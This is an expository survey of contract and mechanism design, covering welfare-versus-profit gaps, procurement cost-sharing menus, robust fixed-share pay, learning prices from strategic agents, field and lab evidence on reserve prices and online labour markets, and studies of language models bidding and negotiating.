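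The publisher hires fewer workers than the planner. With k workers it keeps a fraction 1 − k/10 of a value of 10k, so its profit is largest at k = 5, where it earns 25. Aharoni and colleagues measure the gap between the two goals by dividing the planner's best welfare by the publisher's best profit, here 90/25 = 3.6. This overstates the harm to welfare, since the publisher's team still creates 45 in welfare, of which the workers keep 20.

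How large the gap can get depends on how the workers' contributions combine.

| Value of the team's work | Meaning | Gap between welfare and profit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each worker adds the same amount to any team | Can come close to 4 |
| Submodular | A worker adds less, or no more, to a larger team | At most 5 |
| XOS | There are several possible plans, each crediting every worker with a fixed amount, and the team follows the plan worth most to it | At most 188 |
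| Subadditive | Two teams are never worth more together than apart | Can reach √n − 1 with n workers |
| Supermodular | A worker adds more, or no less, to a larger team | No limit |

Each of the first four classes contains the ones above it. XOS allows some cases that submodularity rules out. For example, one plan might credit only Ann, with 4, while another credits Ann, Bob and Carol with 3 each. Ann alone is then worth 4, any pair that includes her is worth 6, and all three are worth 9. Carol therefore adds 2 to Ann's work but 3 to Ann and Bob's.

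The bound of 5 for submodular values has a short proof. If a team's shares total at most one half, the publisher keeps at least half the value, so its profit is at least half the team's welfare. If nobody in the planner's best team needs a share above one half, the team can be split into three groups. Members join the first group one at a time until the next would push its total share above one half. That next member forms the second group alone, and everyone else forms the third, whose shares must also total less than half. Each worker adds at least as much to its small group as it did to the whole team, so nobody needs a larger share than before. The team's welfare is at most the sum of the three groups' welfare. The first and third groups each have welfare of at most twice the publisher's best profit. The lone worker's welfare is at most the best profit, because a publisher that hires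 one worker pays exactly its cost. The team's welfare is therefore at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 times the best profit. If one member needs more than half, the others together need less than half, and the same reasoning gives 3.

The proof breaks down when workers make each other more productive, because a smaller group may need larger shares. Suppose one worker alone produces 1, two together produce 4, and each has a cost of 1.5. Each adds 3 when the other is working, so each needs a 50% share to cover their cost. The planner hires both, for a welfare of 1. The publisher would earn nothing from the pair because their shares take all the output, and a lone worker costs more than they produce. Its best profit is therefore zero, and the gap is infinite.

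The 188 figure comes from the analysis of an algorithm, and Aharoni and colleagues do not know whether it is tight. The figure falls to about 16 if only the number of workers matters, as is roughly true on many crowdsourcing sites. They also find that for XOS values the gap stays bounded for a planner with a subsidy, as long as the shares total clearly less than 200%.

All these guarantees assume that the publisher knows every worker's cost, so workers earn rents only because their effort is hidden. When types are also hidden, the guarantee of Bollini and colleagues weakens with every additional agent and type, even though only one agent works.

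### When the publisher can see the final bill

Some publishers can also see what the work cost. A government can audit a shipyard's accounts, but it can't tell whether a low cost reflects good management or cheap steel. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) models this situation. Each firm has a hidden innate cost, which is what the job would cost without any effort to economise. The firm can lower its cost below this through effort, which is also hidden, and the publisher sees only the final cost.

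If the publisher reimburses whatever the firm spends, the firm has no reason to economise. If it pays a fixed price, the firm keeps whatever it saves and so makes the efficient effort, but a firm with a low innate cost also keeps the difference between that cost and the price. Suppose innate costs are spread evenly between 10 and 12, and cutting the bill by e costs the firm e²/4 in effort. The efficient cut is 2, which takes effort worth 1. A planner can get every firm to make this cut by paying a fixed price of 11, at which a firm with an innate cost of 12 breaks even. The publisher then pays as much on average as it would by reimbursing everyone, and the firms keep the whole net gain of 1.

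The publisher does better with a menu of cost-sharing contracts, each of which lets the firm keep a different fraction of what it saves. To make a firm with innate cost x cut its bill by e, the publisher must let it keep a fraction e/2 of each unit saved. Every firm with a lower innate cost could pose as this one and collect that fraction of the difference between their innate costs. Garrett (2021), in *Payoff implications of incentive contracting*, writes the publisher's "virtual gain" from the effort as the efficiency gain minus this rent, which in the example is

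e − e²/4 − (x − 10) · e/2.

It is largest at e = 12 − x, which gives these contracts:

| Innate cost | Fraction of savings kept | Final cost | Total payment | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | Half | 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| 12 | None | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The lowest-cost firm has a fixed-price contract, the highest-cost firm has full reimbursement, and the others are in between.

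A menu with a different contract for every innate cost is hard to explain to a procurement office. In *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, Rogerson (2003) asked how much the publisher loses by offering only two options, a fixed price and full reimbursement. If innate costs are evenly spread and the cost of effort is quadratic, as in the example, the two-option menu achieves at least three quarters of the saving from the best menu. The best fixed price in the example is 10. Firms with innate costs up to 11 accept it, and the rest choose reimbursement.

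| Scheme | Publisher's average saving | Firm's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 10, or reimbursement | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One cost-sharing contract, or reimbursement | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Full menu | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Planner's fixed price of 11 for all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the cost-sharing contract in the third row, the publisher reimburses the firm's bill and adds two thirds of any amount by which the bill falls below 10.67. Chu and Sappington propose this combination in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* because Rogerson's menu can do badly when high innate costs are common. A firm makes full effort on a fixed price and none on reimbursement, so under Rogerson's menu the publisher can get effort from high-cost firms only by setting a generous price, which every lower-cost firm also collects. In one of Chu and Sappington's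 cases, the range of innate costs is ten times the most that effort can gain, and half of all firms are in the top 16% of that range. Rogerson's menu then secures less than 20% of the saving from the best menu, while theirs secures more than 80%. Their menu always secures more than 73% within the family of distributions they study.

In each menu in the table, the publisher and the firms gain equally. Garrett (2021) proves that when innate costs are evenly spread, the best menu gives the publisher at least half of the total gain, however hard or easy firms find it to economise. The publisher's guaranteed share can be smaller if high innate costs are more common. But Garrett notes that studies of water, electricity and transport companies tend to find many firms with similar low costs and a long tail of expensive ones, which favours the publisher.

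A publisher may also not know how hard it is for firms to cut costs. *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement* (Garrett, 2014) shows that, in this case, Rogerson's two options minimise the highest average payment the publisher might face. The publisher still has to know the distribution of firms' innate costs.

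## What if the publisher does not even know the distribution of types?

The planner's second-price auction works whatever the distribution of costs. A publisher also sets a reserve price, and the best reserve depends on that distribution, so a publisher with a wrong belief about the distribution can lose significant profit.

Suppose that v = 1 and the publisher believes that the two workers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it sets a reserve of 1/2. If the costs are really spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, neither worker will do the task for that pay, and the publisher earns nothing. It would have earned 1/6 on average with no reserve and 5/24 with the best one, 3/4. The opposite mistake is much cheaper. A publisher that sets a reserve of 3/4 when costs really run from 0 to 1 overpays a little, and earns 0.375 on average instead of 0.417.

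The publisher could ask the workers for their costs and estimate the distribution from the answers. A worker whose answer affects its own pay will exaggerate, so the publisher has to calculate each worker's offer from the other workers' answers. If the publisher has a task for everyone, and there are many workers whose costs are drawn independently from the same distribution, it earns nearly as much as it would if it knew the distribution.

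Basing each worker's offer on the other workers' reported costs can fail badly for particular sets of costs. Suppose 96 workers can each do a task worth 11 to the publisher, and 10 of them have a cost of 1 while 86 have a cost of 10. Offering everybody 1 would earn the publisher 100, and offering everybody 10 would earn 96. But the publisher bases a cheap worker's offer on 9 cheap and 86 expensive workers, for whom 10 is the better offer. It bases an expensive worker's offer on 10 cheap and 85 expensive ones, for whom 1 is better. The cheap workers therefore get 10, the expensive ones refuse 1, and the publisher earns 10. The publisher does better if it randomly splits the workers into two halves and bases each half's offer on the other half's reports. It earns 100 if five cheap workers land in each half, and 88 if they split four and six.

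None of this helps a publisher that buys once from a single supplier.

### Paying a fixed share of the benefit

Bergemann and colleagues ask what a publisher can guarantee itself if it knows how much it values each amount of work but nothing about the agent's costs. The publisher lets the agent choose the amount of work, pays it a fixed share z of the publisher's benefit, and keeps the rest.

Let the benefit from q units be q^σ/σ, where σ lies between 0 and 1. The closer σ is to 1, the more slowly the value of an extra unit falls. Each unit costs the agent c, which only the agent knows. The agent gains

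z·q^σ/σ − c·q,

which is largest at q = (z/c)^(1/(1−σ)). The publisher then keeps

((1 − z)/σ) · (z/c)^(σ/(1−σ)).

A publisher that could see c would order (1/c)^(1/(1−σ)) units, pay exactly what they cost, and keep the whole efficient surplus,

((1 − σ)/σ) · (1/c)^(σ/(1−σ)).

When we divide the publisher's profit by this surplus, c cancels, and what remains is

(1 − z) · z^(σ/(1−σ)) / (1 − σ).

The publisher therefore gets the same fraction of the efficient surplus from every agent, whatever the agent's cost. A larger z brings in more work but leaves the publisher a smaller share of its benefit. The best compromise is z = σ, which makes the fraction σ^(σ/(1−σ)).

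For example, if σ = 1/2, the benefit is 2√q and the publisher pays the agent half of it, √q. An agent with a unit cost of 0.5 delivers 1 unit, receives 1 and gains 0.5. The publisher gets a benefit of 2 and keeps 1. The efficient amount is 4 units, which would give a surplus of 2, so the publisher gets half of that surplus and the agent a quarter. The publisher's share of the efficient surplus approaches 1 as σ nears 0 and 1/e (about 37%) as σ nears 1. Together, the two always get at least 2/e (about 74%) of it.

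Bergemann and colleagues prove that no other payment schedule guarantees the publisher a larger fraction. Suppose that the share it pays out falls as the amount rises, and passes through 60% at 4 units. The payment per extra unit is then lower at 4 units than it would be under a constant share of 60%. An agent whose unit cost equals that payment stops at 4 units, whereas the constant share would have led it to deliver more. The publisher keeps 40% of its benefit in either case, so it does worse than with a constant 60%, which does no better than a constant σ. If the share never falls, it has to level off for very small and very large amounts, because it lies between 0 and 1. Unless it equals σ throughout, it levels off at some other value for very small or very large amounts, and the publisher gets less from agents with extreme costs than it would with a constant σ.

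Virtual cost gives another way to see this. Suppose the publisher did know the distribution, and the probability of a cost of c or lower was (c/m)^α, where m is the highest possible cost. The virtual cost is then c·(1 + 1/α), and the most profitable schedule pays a constant share α/(1 + α) of the benefit, less a fixed fee. As α falls towards σ/(1 − σ) and m grows, the share approaches σ and the fee disappears. In this limit, even a publisher that knows the distribution earns only σ^(σ/(1−σ)) of the efficient surplus on average, so no schedule can guarantee a larger fraction for every cost.

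The guarantee is weaker if the unit cost can rise with the amount. The worst case is an agent whose first units cost nothing and whose later ones all cost the same, because the publisher pays for the free units too. With σ = 1/2, the best share and the guaranteed fraction are then both about 41%. Choosing the share at random raises the guarantee only to about 46%. In general the guarantee is roughly 1 − σ, so it falls to zero as σ nears 1, whereas in the simpler model it was still 37%.

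The scheme also covers designers whose goals lie between the publisher's and the planner's. With rising costs and σ = 1/2, a regulator that counts the agent's profit at half its value should pay out about 62% of the benefit, which guarantees it 62% of the efficient surplus by its own measure. A planner pays out the whole benefit and gets 100%.

### Why a fraction and not regret?

A cautious publisher could instead choose the schedule that maximises its guaranteed profit, or the one that minimises its worst possible regret, where regret is the efficient surplus minus its profit. Bergemann and colleagues argue that both criteria depend too much on which costs the publisher thinks possible.

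If σ = 1/2 again and unit costs are known to lie between 0.1 and 1, the efficient surplus is 1/c, which ranges from 10 down to 1. To maximise its guaranteed profit, the publisher can pay the agent the whole benefit minus 1. The agent then chooses the efficient amount, and the publisher earns 1 at every cost in this range. That is only a tenth of the surplus when the cost is 0.1. If the cost is 1.01, the agent refuses and the publisher earns nothing.

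A publisher that minimises regret instead designs its schedule around the cheapest agent, because losing a tenth of the surplus on that agent counts as much as losing all of it on the most expensive one. It must also know how low the cheapest agent's cost could be, since regret grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. A publisher that offers a fixed share needs to know neither the lowest cost nor the highest. Bergemann and colleagues think this suits a procurement office, which needs one rule for contracts of every size.

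Their criterion works less well for a single indivisible task. Suppose the task is worth 1 and the only worker's cost could be anything from 0 to 1. The worker might refuse any offer below 1, and an offer of 1 leaves no profit, so no fixed offer guarantees any positive fraction of the surplus. The publisher can instead minimize its maximum regret, which is the most profit it could lose by not knowing the worker's cost. With an offer of p, regret is at most p if the worker accepts and at most 1 − p if it refuses, so the best offer is 1/2. The same offer maximizes expected profit when the worker's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

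### Learning from workers who come once

A publisher that hires repeatedly can learn about the agents as it goes. Researchers again measure its losses by regret, now summed over T rounds and usually relative to the best terms the publisher could have offered throughout if it had known the agents. If total regret grows like √T, the average loss per round falls towards zero. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, or 0.01 per round, while T^(2/3) is about 464, or 0.046 per round. Actual regret also depends on constants that these rates leave out.

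If a new worker arrives every round, none of them gains by misleading the publisher. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies this case when effort is hidden too. In one of its examples, a platform pays people to label data, and each worker chooses whether to take care. The platform knows how care affects the quality of the labels, but not how costly care is to each worker, and it sees only the quality. Each contract sets a cut-off, and workers with costs below it take care, so the platform only has to find the right cut-off.

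If the publisher tries many cut-offs, it learns little about each, but if it tries few, it may miss the best one. With a million rounds, a typical compromise in problems of this kind is about 100 cut-offs, and the publisher then loses around 10,000 in total from each source of error. This balance gives the rate T^(2/3). Poiani and colleagues have to space the cut-offs unevenly because profit can change sharply between neighbouring ones. They prove that no method does better than this rate when costs vary arbitrarily from worker to worker.

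If the cost is always the same, the regret falls to about √T. The platform estimates the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, then pays slightly more than its estimate requires. It does this because a payment just below the cut-off would lose the worker's effort altogether, like the reserve that was slightly too low.

The number of quality levels the platform records does not affect these rates, but it does matter when workers can differ in any way and choose among many actions. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (2026) shows that with m outcomes, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows like T^(m/(m+1)). With five outcomes and 10,000 rounds, that is about 2,150, or more than a fifth of a unit per round. A more detailed record of results lets the publisher write finer contracts, but it needs far more hires to learn which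 one to use.

### When the agent is patient

An agent that comes back every day has a reason to mislead the publisher about its cost. Suppose the publisher has a daily task worth 1 and searches for the lowest acceptable pay by halving the range. It first offers 0.5, then 0.25 if the agent accepts or 0.75 if the agent refuses. An agent with a cost of 0.3 that thinks only of today accepts 0.5, and the pay soon settles near 0.3. A patient agent with the same cost refuses everything below 0.75. It loses a few days' work, then earns about 0.45 a day above its cost for as long as the job lasts.

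Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proved that no algorithm avoids this problem entirely. They studied a seller facing a returning buyer, but the argument carries over to hiring. The regret grows at least in proportion to the sum of the agent's discount factors, which measure how much it values each later round compared with the current one. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the constant as one twelfth. An agent that discounts by 1% a round has a sum of about 100, so the publisher can lose at least 8 whatever algorithm it uses. If the agent doesn't discount, the sum is the number of rounds, T, and the publisher does no better than if it ignored everything it had learned.

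A publisher that is more patient than the agent can still learn if it penalizes lying. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) gives a pricing algorithm that deters buyers from falsely refusing, and the algorithm's regret is within a factor of about log T of the lower bound.

*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) closes the remaining gap for a seller with a menu of two options. In the hiring version, a publisher who knows that the agent's cost lies between 0.2 and 0.6 might offer 0.52 for the whole task or 0.36 for 60% of it. An agent with a cost of 0.3 gains 0.22 from the whole task and 0.18 from the smaller job, while an agent with a cost of 0.5 gains 0.02 and 0.06. Agents with costs below 0.4 prefer the whole task, and those with higher costs prefer the smaller job.

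The publisher repeats this menu for many rounds and stops hiring an agent that switches between the options. An agent with a cost of 0.3 that poses as expensive therefore loses 0.04 in every round. The publisher repeats the menu for enough rounds that the total loss exceeds anything the agent could gain afterwards. It then narrows the range of possible costs and starts again with the new range. If the agent chose the whole task, the new range is 0.2 to 0.45. The two possible new ranges overlap around the middle, so an agent with a cost near 0.4 can choose either option and its cost will still be in the new range.

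The resulting regret is proportional to the lower bound and doesn't grow with T. With take-it-or-leave-it offers, regret must grow with T, but only as log log T, which is less than 3 for a million rounds, so the improvement is mainly theoretical. Zuo also shows that asking the agent for its type at the start would earn the publisher no more than the best adaptive menu. But the scheme requires the publisher to know how impatient the agent is and to carry out its threat to drop an agent it still wants.

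In *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025), the publisher initially doesn't know what the agent wants, how often each type occurs, how patient the agent is, or even how its own payoff depends on the agent's type and hidden action. In every round, the agent draws a new type from a fixed distribution, reports a type, which may be false, and chooses its action after seeing what the publisher does. The agent knows everything, including the publisher's algorithm, so it can report falsely today to make the publisher misjudge its preferences and offer better terms later.

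The publisher responds by waiting before it uses what it has seen. If a report cannot affect the terms for the next ℓ rounds, an agent with discount factor γ gives up at most

2B·γ^ℓ/(1 − γ)

in the current round in order to mislead, where B is the largest possible reward. With B = 1, γ = 0.9 and a delay of 100 rounds, that is about 0.0005, so the agent reports almost as if it cared only about today. An agent with γ = 0.99 would need a delay of nearly 1,300 rounds for the same effect.

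The publisher then learns in two stages. First, it offers the agent different lotteries over its own actions and uses the agent's choices to work out each type's preferences, repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The error shrinks quickly, so this takes few rounds. Second, it searches for the best terms. It is optimistic about its own payoff from terms it has not tried, which leads it to explore, but it uses only terms under which honesty is the agent's best choice for every set of preferences that still fits the data.

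Wu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most a constant times √T·(log T)³. Regret here is the publisher's loss relative to a publisher that knows everything and faces an agent that thinks only of the current round. The average loss per round therefore falls to zero in the long run. But even if the constant is 1 and the publisher can lose at most 1 per round, the bound doesn't rule out losing the maximum every round until about 24 million rounds have passed, and the constant can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem does not show that a publisher with a few thousand hires could use it.

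### When nobody can check the work

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a publisher that lacks a different kind of information. The publisher hires several workers to label the same image. It cannot see the right answer, so it pays each worker according to whether their label matches a colleague's. To set the payments, it needs to know what a worker who has seen a cat should expect a colleague to report.

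In their example, cats and tigers are equally common, workers are right 90% of the time, and looking at the image costs a worker 0.1. Two honest workers then agree 82% of the time. If the publisher pays 5/32 for agreement and charges 5/32 for disagreement, an honest worker earns 0.1 on average, exactly the cost of looking, and a worker who guesses earns nothing on average. But if workers are really right only 80% of the time, an honest worker earns only about 0.056 on average, so nobody looks. Payments of 1 and −1 would work for any accuracy above about 66%, but at 90% accuracy they cost the publisher 0.64 per worker instead of 0.1.

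Han and colleagues' method starts with generous payments and reduces them as the publisher learns. At first the publisher buys the right answers from an expert and pays workers for matching them. It then estimates how the workers' reports are related and pays enough to keep honesty worthwhile for any pattern close to the estimate. It recalculates after periods that double in length, and the safety margin shrinks as the data accumulate. With N workers, the regret is about N√T, and no method that keeps workers honest with high probability can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

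The workers in this model care only about the current round. A patient worker could corrupt the estimates, just as the patient agent above misled the publisher about its cost. Also, honesty is best for each worker only if the others are honest, since workers who all answer "cat" without looking always agree.

In a simulation with three workers and a million rounds, no worker gained by lying in any of 1,000 runs. The first phase took roughly 100,000 rounds and, at 3 per expert answer, cost about 300,000, a third of the amount needed to cover the workers' own costs over the whole run. Han and colleagues also set the algorithm's thresholds using the true probabilities, which a real publisher would not know.

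### Trusting an estimate halfway

Whether an estimate is worth using depends on how wrong it might be. Take σ = 1/2 once more, and suppose the publisher estimates that unit costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. The most profitable schedule then pays

√q + 0.05q − 0.26.

Since √q is half the benefit, this is close to the fixed-share scheme with a fee of 0.26. Now suppose the costs are twice as high, running from 0.2 to 2.

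| Average profit | Costs as estimated | Costs twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule fitted to the estimate | 1.64 | 0.59 |
| Half the benefit | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Half the benefit, less a fee of 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Schedule fitted to the true costs | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Efficient surplus | 2.56 | 1.28 |

The estimate raises profit by 28% if it is right, but if it is wrong, the fee drives away every agent with a cost above 1, which is more than half of all agents. The publisher would then have done better to ignore the estimate and pay half the benefit.

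The fitted schedule suits a platform that has bought the same kind of work from thousands of different people, none of whom had a reason to distort the data. The fixed share suits a government buying something new from a supplier it will deal with for years. The government has no data on past costs, and the supplier would have good reason to mislead it if it tried to learn them. A publisher with a little data can combine the two by paying the fixed share and charging about half the fee its estimate recommends. In the example, this does better than the half share alone whether or not the estimate is right.

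## What have experiments and working markets shown?

Reserve prices are the easiest part of the theory to test, because a seller that runs many similar auctions can change the reserve and measure the effect on revenue. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) reports a large field experiment of this kind at Yahoo, where advertisers bid to appear next to search results. Ostrovsky and Schwarz adapted the theory of optimal auctions to that setting and used it to choose new reserves. Revenue rose substantially, as the theory predicts.

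*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment with a large seller of advertising space on web pages. Setting reserve prices raised the seller's revenue by 35% compared with a reserve of zero. The experiment also showed that advertisers need a minimum number of views for a campaign to reach enough people. An advertiser that loses one auction therefore has to make up for it in others, unlike Myerson's bidders, who care only about the item on sale. The study's model of bidding had to include this minimum.

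A rise in revenue is weak evidence that the formula gives the best reserve, because other reserves can raise revenue too. In the example with two workers and a task worth 1, the best reserve of 1/2 raises profit by 25%, but any reserve between 1/4 and 1 earns more than having no reserve. The 35% is also the gain to the seller alone. Measuring the effect on welfare would require knowing how much the advertisers valued the space that went unsold.

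### Do sellers choose the recommended reserve?

Under the standard assumptions, the best reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders. In *Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?*, Davis, Katok and Kwasnica (2011) tested whether people know this. They paid 120 students to act as sellers in 60 auctions each. The bidders were computer programs that bid their true values, so only the seller could make a mistake. These values ranged from 0 to 100. Half the students faced bidders with mostly low values, for whom the best reserve is 42, and the other half faced bidders with mostly high values, for whom it is 63. The students knew the number of bidders before each auction.

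| Average reserve chosen | 1 bidder | 4 bidders | 7 bidders | 10 bidders | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low values | 19.2 | 29.5 | 38.7 | 48.2 | 42 |
| Mostly high values | 52.7 | 61.9 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 63 |
| Low values, with a calculator | 14.2 | 29.1 | 42.4 | 52.4 | 42 |
| High values, with a calculator | 48.4 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 76.0 | 63 |

The students set higher reserves when values were higher, as they should. But they also raised the reserve as the number of bidders grew, and 73% of them did so individually. Some students had a calculator that showed the chance of a sale and the average revenue for any reserve they typed in, but it did not help.

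Mistakes in setting the reserve are expensive only when there are few bidders. With one bidder and mostly low values, a seller that always sets a reserve of 19.2 earns 8.1 on average, compared with 10.5 at the revenue-maximizing reserve. With ten bidders, a reserve of 48.2 instead of 42 costs less than 0.3% of revenue. In the one-bidder case, the lower reserve also raises average welfare from 17.1 to 22.2, out of a possible 25, because the object sells more often.

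Risk aversion would explain why sellers set reserves too low, but not why they raise them when there are more bidders. Davis and colleagues found that a model of regret fits somewhat better. In this model, sellers dislike failing to sell and selling for much less than the winner would have paid. The fear of failing to sell holds the reserve down, but it matters less when there are more bidders.

Long and Tong (2023), in *Replication Report for "Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?"*, repeated the low-value version online, without the calculator, with 41 students in Wisconsin and 40 in Michigan. Each extra bidder raised the average reserve by 3.2 in Wisconsin and 2.8 in Michigan, compared with 3.3 in the original data. The result is therefore solid for students. Professional sellers with money at stake might do better, though real markets are also harder, because a high reserve can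 keep bidders away. Higbee studied eBay auctions of children's toys and estimated that new sellers underestimate this effect. In simulations, correcting their beliefs brought in more bidders and raised profits for both the sellers and the platform.

### Pay on Mechanical Turk

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a publisher posts small tasks at a fixed price and workers take them or leave them. Suppose a task is worth v to the publisher and a share F(w) of the workers who see it accept a payment of w. As in the auctions, the publisher should accept workers up to the point where their virtual cost equals v, so the best payment satisfies

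v = w + F(w)/f(w),

where f(w) is the density of workers' costs at w. Economists usually write this using the elasticity of labour supply, η = w·f(w)/F(w), which is the percentage increase in accepted work when pay rises by 1%. The formula becomes

(v − w)/w = 1/η, or w = v·η/(1 + η).

With an elasticity of 4, the publisher pays 80% of what the task is worth to it. Evenly spread costs starting from 0 imply an elasticity of 1, so the publisher pays half, as in the earlier examples.

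Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimated this elasticity in two ways in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020). One used records of tasks posted on the site to measure whether better-paid batches filled faster. Better-paid tasks may also be harder or longer, so they used machine learning to adjust for the tasks' descriptions, size and time limits. The cleaned data cover about 645,000 batches posted between 2014 and 2017 (appendix, 2018).

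Dube and colleagues also reanalysed experiments that had varied pay at random. In one design, experimenters recruit workers for one task and then make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer for more work. Dube and colleagues looked at 18 studies and kept five. They dropped six because the researchers had posted the pay rates one after another, so the time of posting might explain the results, and three because they could not get the data.

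Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, so a publisher that raises its pay by 10% gets only about 1% more work. The formula implies that the most profitable payment is one eleventh of what the task is worth to the publisher. It is lower still if the publisher can leave the task posted until somebody accepts, because it loses less from a refusal. Such a low elasticity is surprising on a site where workers can switch tasks with a few clicks. The appendix gives two possible explanations: workers may have strong personal tastes for particular tasks, or they may find comparing tasks too much trouble.

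The study does not measure v, so it cannot show that publishers pay one eleventh of the value. It measures how far a publisher could cut pay without losing many workers, and a publisher might not know this or might not want to use it. One indirect sign that publishers do use it is that, across six kinds of task, the better-paid kinds tended to have higher elasticities, as the formula predicts. But six kinds are few, and Dube and colleagues had to measure pay per minute using the time workers were allowed, not the time they took. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of research on employers' wage-setting power, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) also define that power by the elasticity, and warn that it is difficult to infer the elasticity from the gap between pay and value.

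Suppose the elasticity were 0.1 at every level of pay. A profit-maximizing publisher would pay v/11 and get 79% of the workers it would get by paying v. Welfare would be 14% below the planner's, and workers would receive only 8% of the surplus. Profit-seeking would mostly move money from workers to the publisher and reduce welfare relatively little, since few workers leave when pay is low. These figures are rough because they extend the estimate to payments far from those on the site.

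### When the workers name the price

Workers do better on sites where they bid for jobs. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied about 170,000 hourly jobs posted on one large platform between January 2008 and June 2010. In an average month, 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs and 1,100 were hired, so one might expect competition to push bids down to cost.

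Hired workers asked for 28% more than their costs on average. They gained about $1.97 an hour and the buyers $2.27, so the workers got 46% of the total gain. Workers could ask for more than their costs partly because buyers do not treat them as interchangeable, and partly because the average buyer considers only 18 applicants, usually the earliest. Neither was true of the two-worker contest, because its publisher always hired the lower bidder.

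Stanton and Thomas did not observe the workers' costs either. They estimated how sharply buyers react to higher bids, using changes in exchange rates and in competition on similar jobs, and then assumed that workers bid optimally. They checked this in two ways. First, a worker bids about 3.6% less as the sixtieth applicant than as one of the first ten, and their model also predicts that workers pad their bids less as competition grows, though the predicted drop is somewhat smaller. Second, in a 2023 survey, 113 workers reported margins of between 23% and 38%, depending on the question.

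The difference between the 46% and the 8% above fits the point that the party that names the price keeps more of the surplus, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The tasks and the years differ, and the 8% is what the theory would imply for a profit-maximising publisher, while the 46% is estimated from actual hires.

Stanton and Thomas also simulated a 10% tax on buyers, similar to a payroll tax. The tax left both buyers and workers worse off, even when workers received the revenue, mainly because buyers posted fewer jobs. They cite an experiment by John Horton in which buyers subject to a $3 online minimum wage also posted fewer jobs. A planner setting rules for a whole market therefore has to account for the tasks that publishers never post, which models with a fixed task leave out.

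### Language models as bidders

Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in Vickrey's sealed-bid second-price auction, but people often bid more. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), language models bid too little on average. Three copies of a model competed for an item, with values drawn uniformly from $0 to $49. The average bid was below the bidder's value by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B.

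A model that bids too little in this auction might also fail to adjust when the payment rule changes. In theory, each of three bidders should bid two thirds of their value if the winner pays the highest bid, their full value if the winner pays the second-highest, and twice their value if the winner pays the third-highest.

Such a failure would matter to a designer because revenue equivalence assumes that bidders adjust to the rule. Suppose three bidders with values between 0 and 1 always bid 85% of their value. A seller would earn about 0.64 on average if the winner pays the highest bid, 0.43 if it pays the second-highest and 0.21 if it pays the third-highest. If the bidders played the theoretical strategies, the seller would earn 0.5 under each rule. In either case the item would go to the bidder with the highest value, so a planner would have no reason to prefer one rule, but a seller after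 profit should choose the first-price rule if bidders don't adjust. Real bids are noisier, with some $10 or $20 away from the bidder's value, so the bidder with the highest value sometimes loses.

Zhu and colleagues found that changing the auction's format can correct the mistake. In their ascending version, the price rises in steps and each bidder says only whether it will stay in. The right choice is easy to see, because a bidder should stay while the price is below its value. Average errors shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20, and Gemma's fell from $5.30 to $0.30. In the sealed-bid auction, laying out the possible payoffs in the prompt roughly halved the errors, but advice to think about opponents' beliefs made choices worse overall.

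Zhu and colleagues picked the four old models because they still make mistakes. More capable models already bid close to what the item is worth to them, which leaves little to correct. Direct and indirect versions of the same auction therefore differ most when the bidders are less capable.

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found a different weakness in small reasoning models. The model is given its value for an item and a short menu of bids, with the estimated chance of winning at each, and has to choose the bid with the highest expected profit. For example, if the item is worth 10 and bids of 4, 6 and 8 win 40%, 70% and 90% of the time, the expected profits are 2.4, 2.8 and 1.8, so the best bid is 6. The models sometimes passed over the best bid even when it had the highest expected profit in their own written figures, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu.

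### Language models as negotiators

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other 9,840 times. A buyer that knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller that did not. The prompts gave both sides the payoff formulas and the probabilities, but no advice on what to offer.

The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the available surplus before counting the cost of delay. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because it requires hidden information on both sides, and only the buyer has any. But the models took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. If delay is costly, this wastes between 21% and 34% of the surplus, depending on how patient the parties are. Liang and Xu treat that loss as a stress test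 rather than an estimate of what a few seconds of delay would cost a real firm.

The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. The theory assumes that agents refuse losses, so a publisher dealing with weak programs can unintentionally violate individual rationality.

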